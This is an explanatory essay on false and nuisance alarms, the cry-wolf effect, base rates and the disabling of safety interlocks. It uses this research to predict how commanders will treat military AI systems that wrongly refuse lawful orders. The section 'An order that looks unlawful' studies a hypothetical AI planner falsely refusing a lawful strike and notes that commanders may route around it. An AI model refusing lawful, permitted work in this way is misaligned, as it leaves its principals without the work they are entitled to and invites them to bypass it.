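# Nuisance alarms, the cry-wolf effect and disabled safety systems: what they predict for military AI that wrongly refuses orders

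## Warnings, interlocks and refusals: the basic ideas

A warning system monitors for a danger and alerts a person when it detects one. Whether it prevents harm depends on what that person does next. People who receive many false or useless warnings tend to respond late or not at all, and people whose work a safety device keeps blocking often mute it, work around it or remove it. Researchers have studied these habits for about forty years in aircraft, hospitals, control rooms and homes. Armed forces now use AI systems that can object to an instruction or refuse to carry it out, and these systems will refuse some lawful instructions. If the comparison holds, the research on alarms can help predict how commanders will respond to those refusals.

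### False alarms, nuisance alarms and misses

If a smoke alarm above a stove sounds when a pan catches fire, the result is a hit. If there is no fire and the alarm stays silent, the result is a correct rejection. A **miss** is a danger that draws no warning, and a **false alarm** is a warning given when the danger it signals is absent. These four terms come from signal detection theory, the mathematical account of telling a signal from background noise. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) uses them to grade automated aids that watch for faults. With a sensor of fixed quality, a designer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A smoke alarm that sounds at the first wisp of smoke will miss few fires but often go off when someone makes toast, and setting it to wait for thick smoke would reduce those false alarms but catch some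 fires too late.

A device that gives an unwanted alarm is usually not broken. *Smoke Alarms* (Lee and Pineda, 2010), a report by staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, describes how the ionisation type works. A speck of radioactive americium knocks electrons off air molecules inside a small chamber, and the resulting charged particles carry a weak, steady current between two plates. Smoke attaches to those particles and neutralises them, so the current falls and the alarm sounds. Particles from a frying pan have the same effect. Lee and Pineda note that the sensor's reading is usually correct even when there is no dangerous fire.

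In *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires* (2024), an article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the engineer Amy Mensch says that "cooking is almost a fire." A US manufacturing standard that took effect that year requires smoke alarms to stay silent while two hamburger patties broil ten feet away. Alarms that meet the standard detect more kinds of fire than older alarms, but in NIST's test kitchen they were no better overall at ignoring cooking.

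A smoke alarm set off by frying bacon is the standard example of a **nuisance alarm**, a warning that is correct by the system's own rule but of no use to the person who receives it. It is also a false alarm, because there is no fire. But an alarm can be one without being the other. If a short circuit sets off the alarm in a cold, empty kitchen, that is a false alarm but not a nuisance alarm, because the system's rule didn't call for a warning. A terrain warning is a nuisance alarm but not a false one when the pilot is flying low on purpose with the hillside in plain view, since the ground really is close. According to the official notice reported in AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts*, such alerts can become a nuisance or a distraction to pilots.

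Sources define these terms differently. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on cockpit alerts, *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), reserves "false alert" for an alert caused by a failure in the alerting system or its sensor. A "nuisance alert" comes from a system that is "functioning as designed" but is unnecessary in the circumstances. By that usage the bacon alarm is a nuisance alert, whereas a psychologist running an experiment would score it as a false alarm. Some authors use "nuisance alarm" for every unwanted alarm, so counts from different studies do not always measure the same thing. False and nuisance alerts also need different remedies. A technician can repair a failed sensor, but a working sensor with an unhelpful rule needs a different rule, more information or a different location. Lee and Pineda, for example, recorded fewer nuisance alarms when the device was more than 10 to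 15 feet from the stove.

The **base rate** is how often the danger occurs among all the occasions the system judges. Kitchens produce smoke daily and fires hardly ever, so the base rate of fire is very low. The **positive predictive value** is the share of warnings that are true, and a low base rate lowers it even when the sensor is good. People who live or work with an alarm learn this share from experience. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), reports a 2010 poll in which 73% of the people whose smoke alarm had gone off in the past year said cooking was the cause.

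### How people respond

The **cry-wolf effect** is the tendency to respond less often or more slowly to warnings after repeated false alarms. The term goes back to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who published *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* in 1984. Delay is the mild form of the effect, and Dixon and colleagues treat outright disregard as the extreme form. An unreliable alarm may also weaken people's response to reliable ones. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper on air traffic control, suggests that if a system's false warnings of aircraft conflicts are frequent and sound the same as its other alerts, controllers might come to disregard its alerts generally.

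People sometimes respond slowly to a warning because they are **cross-checking**, which means testing it against other information before acting on it. For example, a cook might glance at the stove before reaching for the extinguisher. Indifference can also delay a response, but its consequences in a real fire are very different. A study that reports only reaction times can't show which of the two caused a delay.

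Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, suggested dividing responses to a warning system into compliance and reliance in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), and developed the idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). **Compliance** is taking the action a warning calls for when it sounds. **Reliance** is carrying on without checking while the system is silent. A tenant complies with a fire alarm by leaving the building when it sounds, and relies on it by going to bed without checking the stove, trusting that the alarm would have sounded if there were a fire. Dixon and colleagues found that an aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, although one might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and misses to reduce only reliance.

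*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) uses a broader pair of terms for automation in general. **Misuse** means trusting automation too much, and **disuse** means neglecting it, ignoring it or switching it off. (Misuse here does not mean malicious use, as it normally does in writing about AI.) Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced many of them to designers who had set the threshold without considering the base rate. They used a third term, **abuse**, for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on the people who must work with it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so part of the responsibility for them lies with designers and managers. Military researchers soon adopted these terms. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory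 report, starts from the observation that operators often both misuse and disuse automation.

**Automation bias** is following a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, review the research and distinguish two forms of the error. Undue compliance leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt despite better evidence against it. Undue reliance leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a visible problem because no prompt appeared.

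Many writers attribute these effects to complacency, but Alberdi and colleagues resist that explanation. In their study of computer aids for reading mammograms, the effects appeared among readers who said they mistrusted the tool. People can therefore distrust a system's warnings and still assume that nothing is wrong when it gives none. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, treats automation bias as a serious problem for military AI. A forecast that commanders will ignore their machines has to account for this tendency to over-rely on them.

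### Interlocks, and what it takes to disable them

Unlike the devices described so far, which leave the decision to a person, an **interlock** stops an action, or forces a safe one, until a condition is met. The Fabricator's *Interlocks as machine safety devices* gives the household examples of a food processor whose motor will not run with the guard off and a car whose engine will start only in Park. A person can ignore one warning and still heed the next. To get past an interlock, though, they have to defeat it, perhaps by taping over a switch, and the tape is usually still there later, when the interlock would have prevented an injury. Standards writers expect people to try this, and ISO 14119:2024, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, includes guidance on making defeat less likely.

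The food processor also shows that people disable safety devices for reasons other than inaccuracy. Its interlock may always detect correctly whether the guard is on, but a cook in a hurry tapes down the switch because the guard is slow to fit and awkward to clean. A more accurate sensor would not change that. People disable smoke alarms because most of the warnings are wrong about fire, so better accuracy would help a great deal. Studies and accident reports often fail to separate these two causes, and both can be present in practice, but they lead to different predictions. People will keep using a system that errs less if errors are their reason for disabling it, but they may disable even a perfect system if obeying it is too much trouble.

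**Disabling** here means muting, inhibiting (preventing an alert from appearing), bypassing or removing a warning or an interlock. Some disabling is legitimate, and regulators provide for it. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, the rule for cockpit alerts on large aircraft in force since January 2011, requires that pilots be able to acknowledge and silence most warnings and cautions. It is much stricter about the control that silences a faulty alert. Pilots must not be able to operate it by "habitual reflexive action", and the cockpit must show unmistakably that the alert is suppressed. The accompanying guidance does not accept pulling circuit breakers as the main way to silence a false alert.

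Disabling happens at three levels, which differ in who acts and in how long the effect lasts:

- One operator ignores or mutes the device. The cook presses the hush button, or goes on frying under the noise. The next person to use the kitchen still has a working alarm.
- A crew makes it routine. The tenants of a shared house take the battery out before every Sunday breakfast and show each newcomer how. Nobody decides anything any more, and nobody may remember to put the battery back.
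- An organisation or a buyer removes the function. The landlord has the alarms taken down, or orders a model without the feature that caused the complaints. Tenants who never burned a slice of toast lose the protection too.

The cockpit rule mainly guards against a single operator hastily switching off an alert. It does much less to prevent a habit shared by the whole crew, and a notice that an alert is off doesn't help in an aircraft whose buyer never ordered the alert. An organisation can also have good reason to remove an alarm. A landlord who replaces ionisation alarms near the stove with photoelectric ones, which detect smoke by the light it scatters, eliminates many nuisance alarms and keeps the protection. Evidence from one level does not automatically apply to another. An experiment in which students ignore a buzzer, for example, is weak evidence about what a ministry of defence will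 buy.

### An order that looks unlawful

Suppose a commander orders an AI planning system to prepare a strike on a building that the system's map data list as a school. The pupils left weeks ago, the enemy now stores rockets there, and a legal adviser has reviewed the strike and found it lawful. None of this is in the system's data, so the order looks like an attack on children. The system might respond with an **objection**, a statement that the order seems unlawful or wrong, which leaves the commander free to proceed. An objection resembles a warning, and this one resembles the bacon alarm because the rule against helping to attack schools is sound and the system applied it correctly to the data it had. The commander can check the objection against the adviser's report or, after twenty equally groundless ones, dismiss it unread.

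The system might instead produce no plan at all. That is a **refusal**, an AI system's failure to carry out an order or answer a request because the system judges it impermissible. Since the order was lawful, it is a **false refusal**. A refusal resembles an interlock in that the work stops until the commander satisfies the system or gets around it, by rewording the order, handing the job to a staff officer or another model, or asking for a version without the restriction. But a food processor's interlock stops the motor for everybody, while an AI that refuses withholds only its own work, which matters little to a unit that can manage without it. The commander can also tell the system about the rockets and may get a different answer, whereas a smoke alarm can't respond to an explanation. The comparison with warnings and interlocks is therefore an analogy, and we need evidence to tell how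 far it holds.

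## Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

When danger is rare enough, even a very accurate, well-designed detector will be wrong almost every time it sounds. The arithmetic behind this also shows when people are right to ignore such a detector.

### Overlapping evidence and the threshold

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to detect electronic signals, and psychologists later applied it to many kinds of diagnosis. It starts from the fact that evidence is usually ambiguous. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure inside the eye. In their simplified example, pressure ranges from 0 to 40 units in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones. A reading between 10 and 40 could therefore come from either kind of eye, however carefully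 the doctor takes it.

A doctor who has to answer yes or no therefore needs a **threshold**, and answers yes to any reading at or above it. With the threshold at 30, healthy eyes that read 30 or higher are false alarms, and diseased eyes that read below 30 are misses. Lowering the threshold to 20 catches more diseased eyes but also causes more false alarms. Raising it above 40 eliminates the false alarms, but the doctor then misses most of the diseased eyes.

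**Sensitivity**, in this theory, is how well the evidence separates the two groups. Medical writers often use the word for the hit rate alone. A better instrument or an additional test can raise sensitivity and so reduce both kinds of error, which moving the threshold cannot do. Some overlap between the groups nearly always remains. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, says that however accurate an algorithm for selecting airline passengers for extra screening is, some harmless people will score higher than some dangerous ones.

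Swets and colleagues use mammograms to illustrate the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. A radiologist who calls for further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might raise those figures to 95 and 50. Plotting such pairs for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and choosing a threshold means choosing a point on it. The area under the curve measures sensitivity, from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for perfect discrimination.

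The lower threshold finds 15 more of every 100 cancers and flags 30 more of every 100 healthy women, but healthy women far outnumber women with cancer. If 1 woman in 200 has cancer, a clinic that screens 20,000 women will see 100 with cancer and 19,900 without. The lower threshold then finds 15 more cancers and flags 5,970 more healthy women.

### Why designers set thresholds low

Designers set an alarm's threshold before anyone uses the device, and they have good reason to set it low, because people blame them far more readily for missed dangers than for needless alarms. A smoke alarm that fails to sound during a fatal fire can lead to an investigation and a lawsuit, but one that sounds over burnt toast only interrupts someone for half a minute.

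Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), note that designers typically choose low alarm thresholds because they assume misses are worse than false alarms. In the paper's experiments, student pilots watched a simulated cockpit display that warned of conflicts with other aircraft. The researchers tested the display at two thresholds, with 80 encounters at each. At the neutral threshold it missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. At the low threshold it missed 4 and gave 16, so the total stayed at 20 errors.

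Hospitals have the same problem. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2019) says that equipment manufacturers deliberately choose default settings that will not miss true events, and that most of the resulting alarms have a low positive predictive value. It cites a count of 359 alarms per procedure, or about 1.2 a minute.

A low threshold is sometimes right. Swets and colleagues explain that the best threshold depends on the consequences of errors and on the base rate. It should be lower when catching the danger matters more and higher when the danger is rarer. Parasuraman and Riley complained that designers who fear misses consider how harmful a miss would be but may forget how rare the danger is.

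### The share of alarms that are true

Suppose danger is present on 1 occasion in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of dangers but also sounds on 5% of safe occasions. Over 100,000 occasions, it catches 95 of the 100 dangers and sounds falsely on 4,995 of the 99,900 safe occasions. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are true, so its positive predictive value is about 1.9%.

The general formula does the same sum with letters. Let p be the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. True alarms make up a share p × h of all occasions, and false alarms a share (1 − p) × f. Then:

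Positive predictive value = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, applied to an alarm. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), set out the same derivation and argue that a rational person's compliance should depend on the probability that an alarm is true, not on how far they can trust the system's silence. In the example, the silence is highly trustworthy, since only 5 of the 94,910 occasions when the detector stays quiet are dangerous, about 1 in 19,000.

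| How often danger occurs | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 58% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1 in 50 | 95% | 5% | 28% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 5% | 95% |

Catching every danger barely changes the share of alarms that are true, because false alarms still far outnumber true ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises that share to about 49%, but this takes a much better detector. If the designer instead reaches 0.1% by raising the original detector's threshold, it will catch about 58% of dangers, assuming the evidence on safe and dangerous occasions follows bell curves of equal width. As a rough rule, about half of alarms are true when the false-alarm rate equals the rate of danger.

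A poor detector can have a much higher share of true alarms than this one if danger is common. At the neutral setting, the display in Wickens and Colcombe's experiment caught only 78% of conflicts and gave alarms in 29% of the harmless encounters. Yet 36 of its 46 alarms were true, because more than half of the encounters were conflicts.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied this reasoning to cars. Engineers had by then developed alarm systems with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates, but a collision is so unlikely at any one moment of driving that only a small proportion of the warnings would be true. Experience with other technologies had shown that drivers dislike false warnings. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had already concluded more generally that even very sensitive detectors with very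 strict thresholds often have a low predictive value. The same arithmetic applies to other rare events, such as fires and unlawful orders.

Developers and operators can therefore look at the same machine and disagree about whether it works. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017), written for managers of US military and homeland security programmes, gives the example of a cargo scanner that screens 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. It flags 90 of the items with explosives and 500 of the 10,000 harmless ones. The developer sees a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the operator who opens the 590 flagged items finds explosives in only 15% of them.

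Cazares proposes a second, more expensive scanner that examines only the 590 flagged items. In the example, it flags 108 of them, and 88 of those contain explosives. The share of alarms that are true rises to 81%, while the overall detection rate falls only from 90% to 88%. Most of the gain comes from the higher base rate among the items that reach the second scanner. The gain also depends on the two scanners making different mistakes. If dense cheese triggers both, the second scanner will mostly repeat the first one's errors.

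### When obeying an alarm pays

An alarm that is true 1.9% of the time may still be worth obeying. Let C be the cost of a needless response, such as evacuating a building when there is no fire. Let L be the further loss from ignoring a true alarm, over and above what responding to it would have cost. If the probability of danger is q, a person who always obeys wastes (1 − q) × C per alarm on average, and a person who always ignores loses q × L. Obeying is cheaper when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × C, which rearranges to:

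q > C ÷ (C + L)

If L is 100 times C, the alarm is worth obeying whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. Here the probability is 1.9%, so the alarm is worth obeying. Obeying all 5,090 alarms wastes 4,995C on needless responses but prevents losses of 9,500C. If L is only 20 times C, the threshold rises to 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, and the same alarm is no longer worth obeying. Doing so would still waste 4,995C but prevent losses of only 1,900C. This detector breaks even when L is about 53 times C.

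Doctors reason this way about treatment. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, a report from the National Academies, describes patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung who are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. Many physicians say they would start treatment if the probability of a clot were 5 to 10%. By the formula, they count the loss from an untreated clot as 9 to 19 times the cost of needless treatment. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a cost of 5 units to an unneeded intervention, 15 to a disease that doctors detect and treat, and 95 to an undetected one. C is then 5 and L is 95 − 15 = 80, so intervening is worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 6%.

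Ignoring an alarm that is nearly always false can be sensible or a serious mistake, depending on how burdensome each response is and how much harm a missed danger would do. A report that operators ignored a system whose alarms were false 98% of the time therefore does not by itself show that they behaved badly.

The rule also implies that a rational operator who can't tell one alarm from the next obeys all of them or none (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014, *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*). In experiments, many people instead respond to roughly the share of alarms they believe to be true, a habit called probability matching.

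Cross-checking can be better than either policy. At L = 20C, ignoring the alarm leads to an average loss of 0.37C each time it sounds. A check that showed whether the danger was real would therefore be worthwhile if the loss from checking was less than about a third of the loss from a needless response. The check has to be quick enough to leave time to act, and Manzey and colleagues note that it also takes attention from other work. They expect people to check mainly when an alarm seems neither clearly credible nor clearly worthless.

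### Where the model fails in organisations

The rule assumes that the person knows the probabilities, that each alarm is a separate event, and that whoever decides also bears the consequences. In most workplaces, none of these assumptions is fully true.

Operators have to estimate from experience the probability that an alarm is true. Manzey and colleagues suggest that they can estimate this fairly well, but not the hit and false-alarm rates behind it. Even so, learning the probability takes a long time when true alarms are rare. With the 1.9% detector, about 39% of operators would get through their first fifty alarms without meeting a true one, and the device would look worthless to them. If L is 100 times C, they would be wrong to ignore it, but they could not learn that from their experience.

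Cazares also points out that the frequency of real threats varies with time and place, and that nobody knows it exactly in the field. Suppose a sentry has learned to ignore the detector at a post where danger occurs once in 1,000 occasions. If an attack becomes likely and danger rises to 1 in 50, 28% of the alarms will be true, but the sentry formed the habit of ignoring them when danger was rare. Buyers can make the opposite mistake and trust a detector too much. To save money, Cazares recommends testing detectors on samples in which half the items are threats, then recalculating the predictive value for realistic conditions. A buyer who skipped the recalculation would expect 95% of alarms to be true, and would find it hard to understand why the troops had switched the detector off.

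Alarms also come in clusters. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues cite an estimate that a major incident in a nuclear power station can set off 50 to 300 alarms a minute. Most of these have a common cause, so the operator gets hundreds of warnings about one event. A reading that hovers near its limit can also trigger the same alarm repeatedly when little is wrong. After ten such alarms, the operator has good reason to doubt the next one, but may still doubt the alarm when the reading has really changed.

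Stanton and colleagues tested whether the pace of alarms matters by asking 45 people to pick out target alarms from a scrolling list while doing a second task. Participants detected targets less well when messages arrived every second than when they arrived every four or eight seconds. Whether targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages had no significant effect. Each condition had only five participants. They had to classify every message, so the experiment measured their ability to spot alarms, not their willingness to act on them. It suggests that people can miss alarms when messages arrive too quickly, even if they are trying to respond.

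The assumption about losses matters most for disabling. An operator who stops work for an alarm immediately loses time and perhaps irritates a supervisor. If the operator ignores a true alarm, much of the loss falls on passengers, patients or the employer. Suppose that, for the organisation as a whole, the loss from ignoring a true alarm (L) is 100 times the loss from stopping work (C), but the operator bears all of C and only a fifth of L. For the operator, L is then only 20 times C. Obeying an alarm with a 1.9% chance of being true is worthwhile for the organisation but not for the operator, who may ignore it even knowing all the probabilities.

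Designers, by contrast, are held responsible for misses but are little affected by interruptions, so they have reason to set the threshold lower than the organisation would want. Designers then choose how often the alarm sounds, another group chooses whether to respond, and neither bears all the consequences of its choice. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that in health care it is often unclear whether the chosen balance between misses and false alarms matches the values of the people it affects. Decision makers may be unwilling to reveal that balance, or unaware of it.

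The formula also separates the two reasons people disable safety systems. A better detector raises q but doesn't change L, which is the benefit of responding to a true alarm minus the burden of responding. For the cook who finds the food processor's guard more trouble than the injury it would probably prevent, L is negative, so no gain in accuracy can make compliance worthwhile.

In a 1988 article, *Why are people turning off our alarms?*, the psychologist Robert Sorkin considered why people disable alarms they could simply ignore. According to Stanton and colleagues' summary of his argument, people were regularly disabling warning systems in locomotives, aircraft and process plants, where the dangers could be life-threatening. Sorkin suggested that high alarm rates, unpleasant signals and false alarms made the systems hinder the people they were meant to help, and he urged designers to treat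 the person and the alarm as one system.

C doesn't include the unpleasantness of the signal itself, and a loud horn disturbs the people who ignore it as much as those who obey. An operator who has decided that responding isn't worthwhile therefore sees little reason to leave the horn on. But once it is silenced, neither that operator nor anyone else on duty can decide to start responding to it when the danger becomes more likely. Cazares cites a newspaper report of such a case at Los Angeles International Airport in 2006. After a radar system gave a false alarm, controllers turned off its audible alert. Two days later a turboprop taking off narrowly missed a regional jet, in the airport's closest call on the ground in two years.

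## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and compliance

In a laboratory, researchers can fix the share of alarms that are true, pay people for good decisions and record what they do. These experiments generally find a cry-wolf effect, but its size varies widely. It can nearly vanish when people are able to check an alarm, and return when they are too busy to check.

### Cancelled shocks

The earliest experiments used electric shocks. Breznitz told volunteers that a shock was coming, cancelled it, then announced another to see whether the second announcement had less effect. He looked for this drop, which he called the false alarm effect, both in people's fear and in what they did to protect themselves.

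Heart rate is a usable but ambiguous measure of fear. In *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, Hess and Breznitz made 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half of them also had to do a stressful task, which ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. This group relaxed when the task ended, and their heart rates indicated less fear of the shock, although it was just as certain as before. A heart rate that indicates less fear after a cancelled threat may therefore not mean that the person has stopped believing the warnings.

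Protective behaviour is closer to what matters in practice. In one series, Breznitz gave participants three successive warnings over the three minutes before the shock, and they could act to protect themselves at any point. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz suspected that the timing of this decision was key to the relationship between fear and protection, and used instructions to change that timing in the next experiment.

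### How quickly and how often people respond

Later researchers gave participants other work to do, so that responding to an alarm interfered with it. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) paid people both for accuracy in a tracking task and for responding quickly to warnings, and varied the share of warnings that were true. People responded quickly when that share was high and slowly when it was low. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick when at least 39% of warnings were true, and most were slow when only 25% were. When the share was middling to low, response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow.

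Getty and colleagues judged these strategies essentially optimal for the payments on offer. The cry-wolf effect here was not a mistake, since a participant who kept tracking for a moment before turning to a warning that was probably false lost little.

*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) measured how often people responded to alarms, rather than how quickly. In the experiment, 138 students at the University of Central Florida worked on two computer tasks while alarms interrupted them. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task changed response rates only modestly.

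Matching is a poor policy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones, even though it feels like a sensible compromise. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time. A person who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time, because most of the alarms they ignore are true. If only 25% are true, ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time, and matching is again right 62.5% of the time. Both comparisons assume that responding to a false alarm and ignoring a true one are equally harmful.

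Some apparent matching may come from averaging over people who behave very differently. In the first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected about six containers a minute and showed a red light for those it classified as faulty. The student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, and could not check it. During the task, students also did mental arithmetic to order supplies. In all five groups, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, from 5% to 81%, so that alarms were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Everyone practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw a table of the system's actual hits and errors.

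By the second half of the session, the average student responded to about 16% of alarms in the lowest group and nearly all of them in the top two. Individual students were often more extreme than these averages, which look like matching at the lower end. Of the 56 students, 35 either responded to at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%. In the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 students ignored almost all of them, 16 responded to some and three responded to almost all. Those who responded to some usually responded to a larger share of alarms than were true, such as 66% where half were true. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to simply ignore an alarm.

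An average response rate of 50% can therefore mean that everyone responds half the time, or that half the people always respond and the other half never do. In the second case, whether anyone responds to a true alarm depends on who is on duty.

People may also develop more fixed habits with experience. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students operate a simulated surveillance drone. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred and could switch to a second screen to search four photographs for human figures. An automated aid announced danger or safety, and 70% of its danger alerts were true. Over 100 ten-second trials, the share of alerts that students followed without looking at the photographs rose from 29% to 54%. The number of students who did this for more than 90% or less than 10% of alerts rose from 23 in the first quarter of the session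 to 31 in the last, when they were split almost evenly between the two extremes.

Any student who looked at the photographs every time would fall into the group at the low extreme, so those students were not necessarily ignoring the alerts. The change over the session came mainly from students who started to trust the aid. Their tracking improved while their detection of threats stayed about the same. With an aid that was usually right, experience led to less checking, which is how automation bias might begin.

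### Do false alarms also weaken reliance?

Meyer's distinction leads to the testable prediction that false alarms should reduce only compliance, since they give people no reason to doubt an aid's silence, and that misses should reduce only reliance. If the prediction holds, a low threshold causes problems only when the alarm sounds, and people can give their full attention to other work between alarms.

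Dixon and Wickens (2006) tested this with pilots who steered a simulated drone through waypoints, searched for targets and watched four gauges. An aid sounded an alarm when it detected a system failure. Dixon and colleagues report that additional misses reduced only reliance, while additional false alarms seemed to reduce both compliance and reliance, though the statistical evidence for the effect on reliance was weak. A partial replication with eye tracking found that frequent false alarms made pilots look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks.

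Participants in those experiments typically met only two or three errors of the more common kind, so Dixon and colleagues designed a study with many more, published in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a ball on target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the reading left a safe range. One group had no aid for detecting these failures, and one had a perfect aid. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures in 80 trials but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

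| Aid | Average time to respond to a failure | Time to respond when a true alarm sounded | Detection score (0 is guesswork) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | no alarm | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

False alarms clearly reduced compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with a perfect aid. False alarms also reduced reliance. In the seconds before any alarm sounded, these students had an average tracking error of 243, compared with 131 or less for students with a perfect aid or none, apparently because they were watching the gauge when they could have left it to the aid. The group whose aid missed failures had a tracking error of 182 but responded to alarms as fast as the group with the perfect aid, so misses affected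 only reliance, as predicted.

The students who received many false alarms agreed with 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones, so they must have looked at the gauge rather than simply disregarding the alarms. Dixon and colleagues therefore interpret the delay as double-checking. These students still detected failures more slowly and less accurately than those with no aid.

False alarms may not have destroyed the students' trust in the aid's silence. This aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so a student who glanced at the gauge early in a trial may have been preparing for an alarm that was very likely to come. Dixon and colleagues raise this possibility. They also suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to regard the aid as generally unreliable, without distinguishing false alarms from misses.

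Other experiments found no such damage to reliance. In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments, pilots whose display had the low threshold controlled the simulated aircraft better than those with the neutral one, with a tracking error of 245 against 274, which suggests that they devoted less attention to checking for missed conflicts. They also distinguished conflicts from harmless traffic much more accurately. They responded about a second later, but only in some conditions. However, about 70% of these alerts were true, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming that the benefits would persist if a much smaller share were true. They could not fully explain the gain in accuracy, and they tested only 12 pilots at each threshold.

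The students in Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant experiment also kept the two judgements separate. In the group where 90% of alarms were false, people relied fully on the green light that indicated a good container. Misses had a much stronger effect on reliance. When the students could check containers, those who met about one miss per 100 containers checked almost none of the green lights, while those who met about four checked around 40%.

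False alarms can therefore weaken reliance, but they don't always. The clearest case of weakened reliance comes from an experiment in which the aid sounded on nine trials out of ten and participants could see a gauge beside it at any moment. Designers shouldn't count on people staying relaxed between alarms, or assume that every false alarm makes people trust silence less.

### How accurate an aid has to be

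An aid that makes enough mistakes is worse than no aid. Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed the experiments on imperfect diagnostic aids to estimate how accurate an aid must be to help. According to Schuler and Yang, the review concluded that an aid that is correct less than 70% of the time may not be worth using. Wickens and Colcombe cite the same review, along with one other study, for a threshold of around 75%. They add that people may continue to depend on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it.

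The figure is a useful rough guide to experiments like these, but the threshold must vary with how well a person would do alone, because an aid helps most when it is better at the task than its user. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study did very well without help, so an aid could add little. The type of error also matters. Both of the study's imperfect aids were correct on 60% of trials, but only the one that gave many false alarms led to significantly worse performance than no aid.

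A more serious problem is that the percentage counts correct silence, which makes it misleading when danger is rare. If danger occurred once in 1,000 occasions, a detector that never sounded would be correct 99.9% of the time but useless. Even the detector whose alarms were true only 1.9% of the time was correct on 95% of occasions, far above the 70% threshold. In the experiments of Dixon and colleagues, Wickens and Colcombe, and Schuler and Yang, by contrast, danger was present on between a third and just over half of trials. Knowing that a system is more than 70% accurate is therefore almost no help in predicting whether people will respond to it in the field.

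### When people can check

In most workplaces, people can cross-check an alarm they doubt. Manzey and colleagues added this option to the chemical plant in their other three experiments, and it changed people's behaviour more than anything else the researchers tried.

| Experiment | Students | Could they check an alarm? | Other tasks | Usual response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
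| 1 | 56 | No | One | Ignore it |
| 2 | 80 | Yes | One | Check it |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, but it took longer | One | Check it |
| 4 | 60 | Yes | Two | Ignore it |

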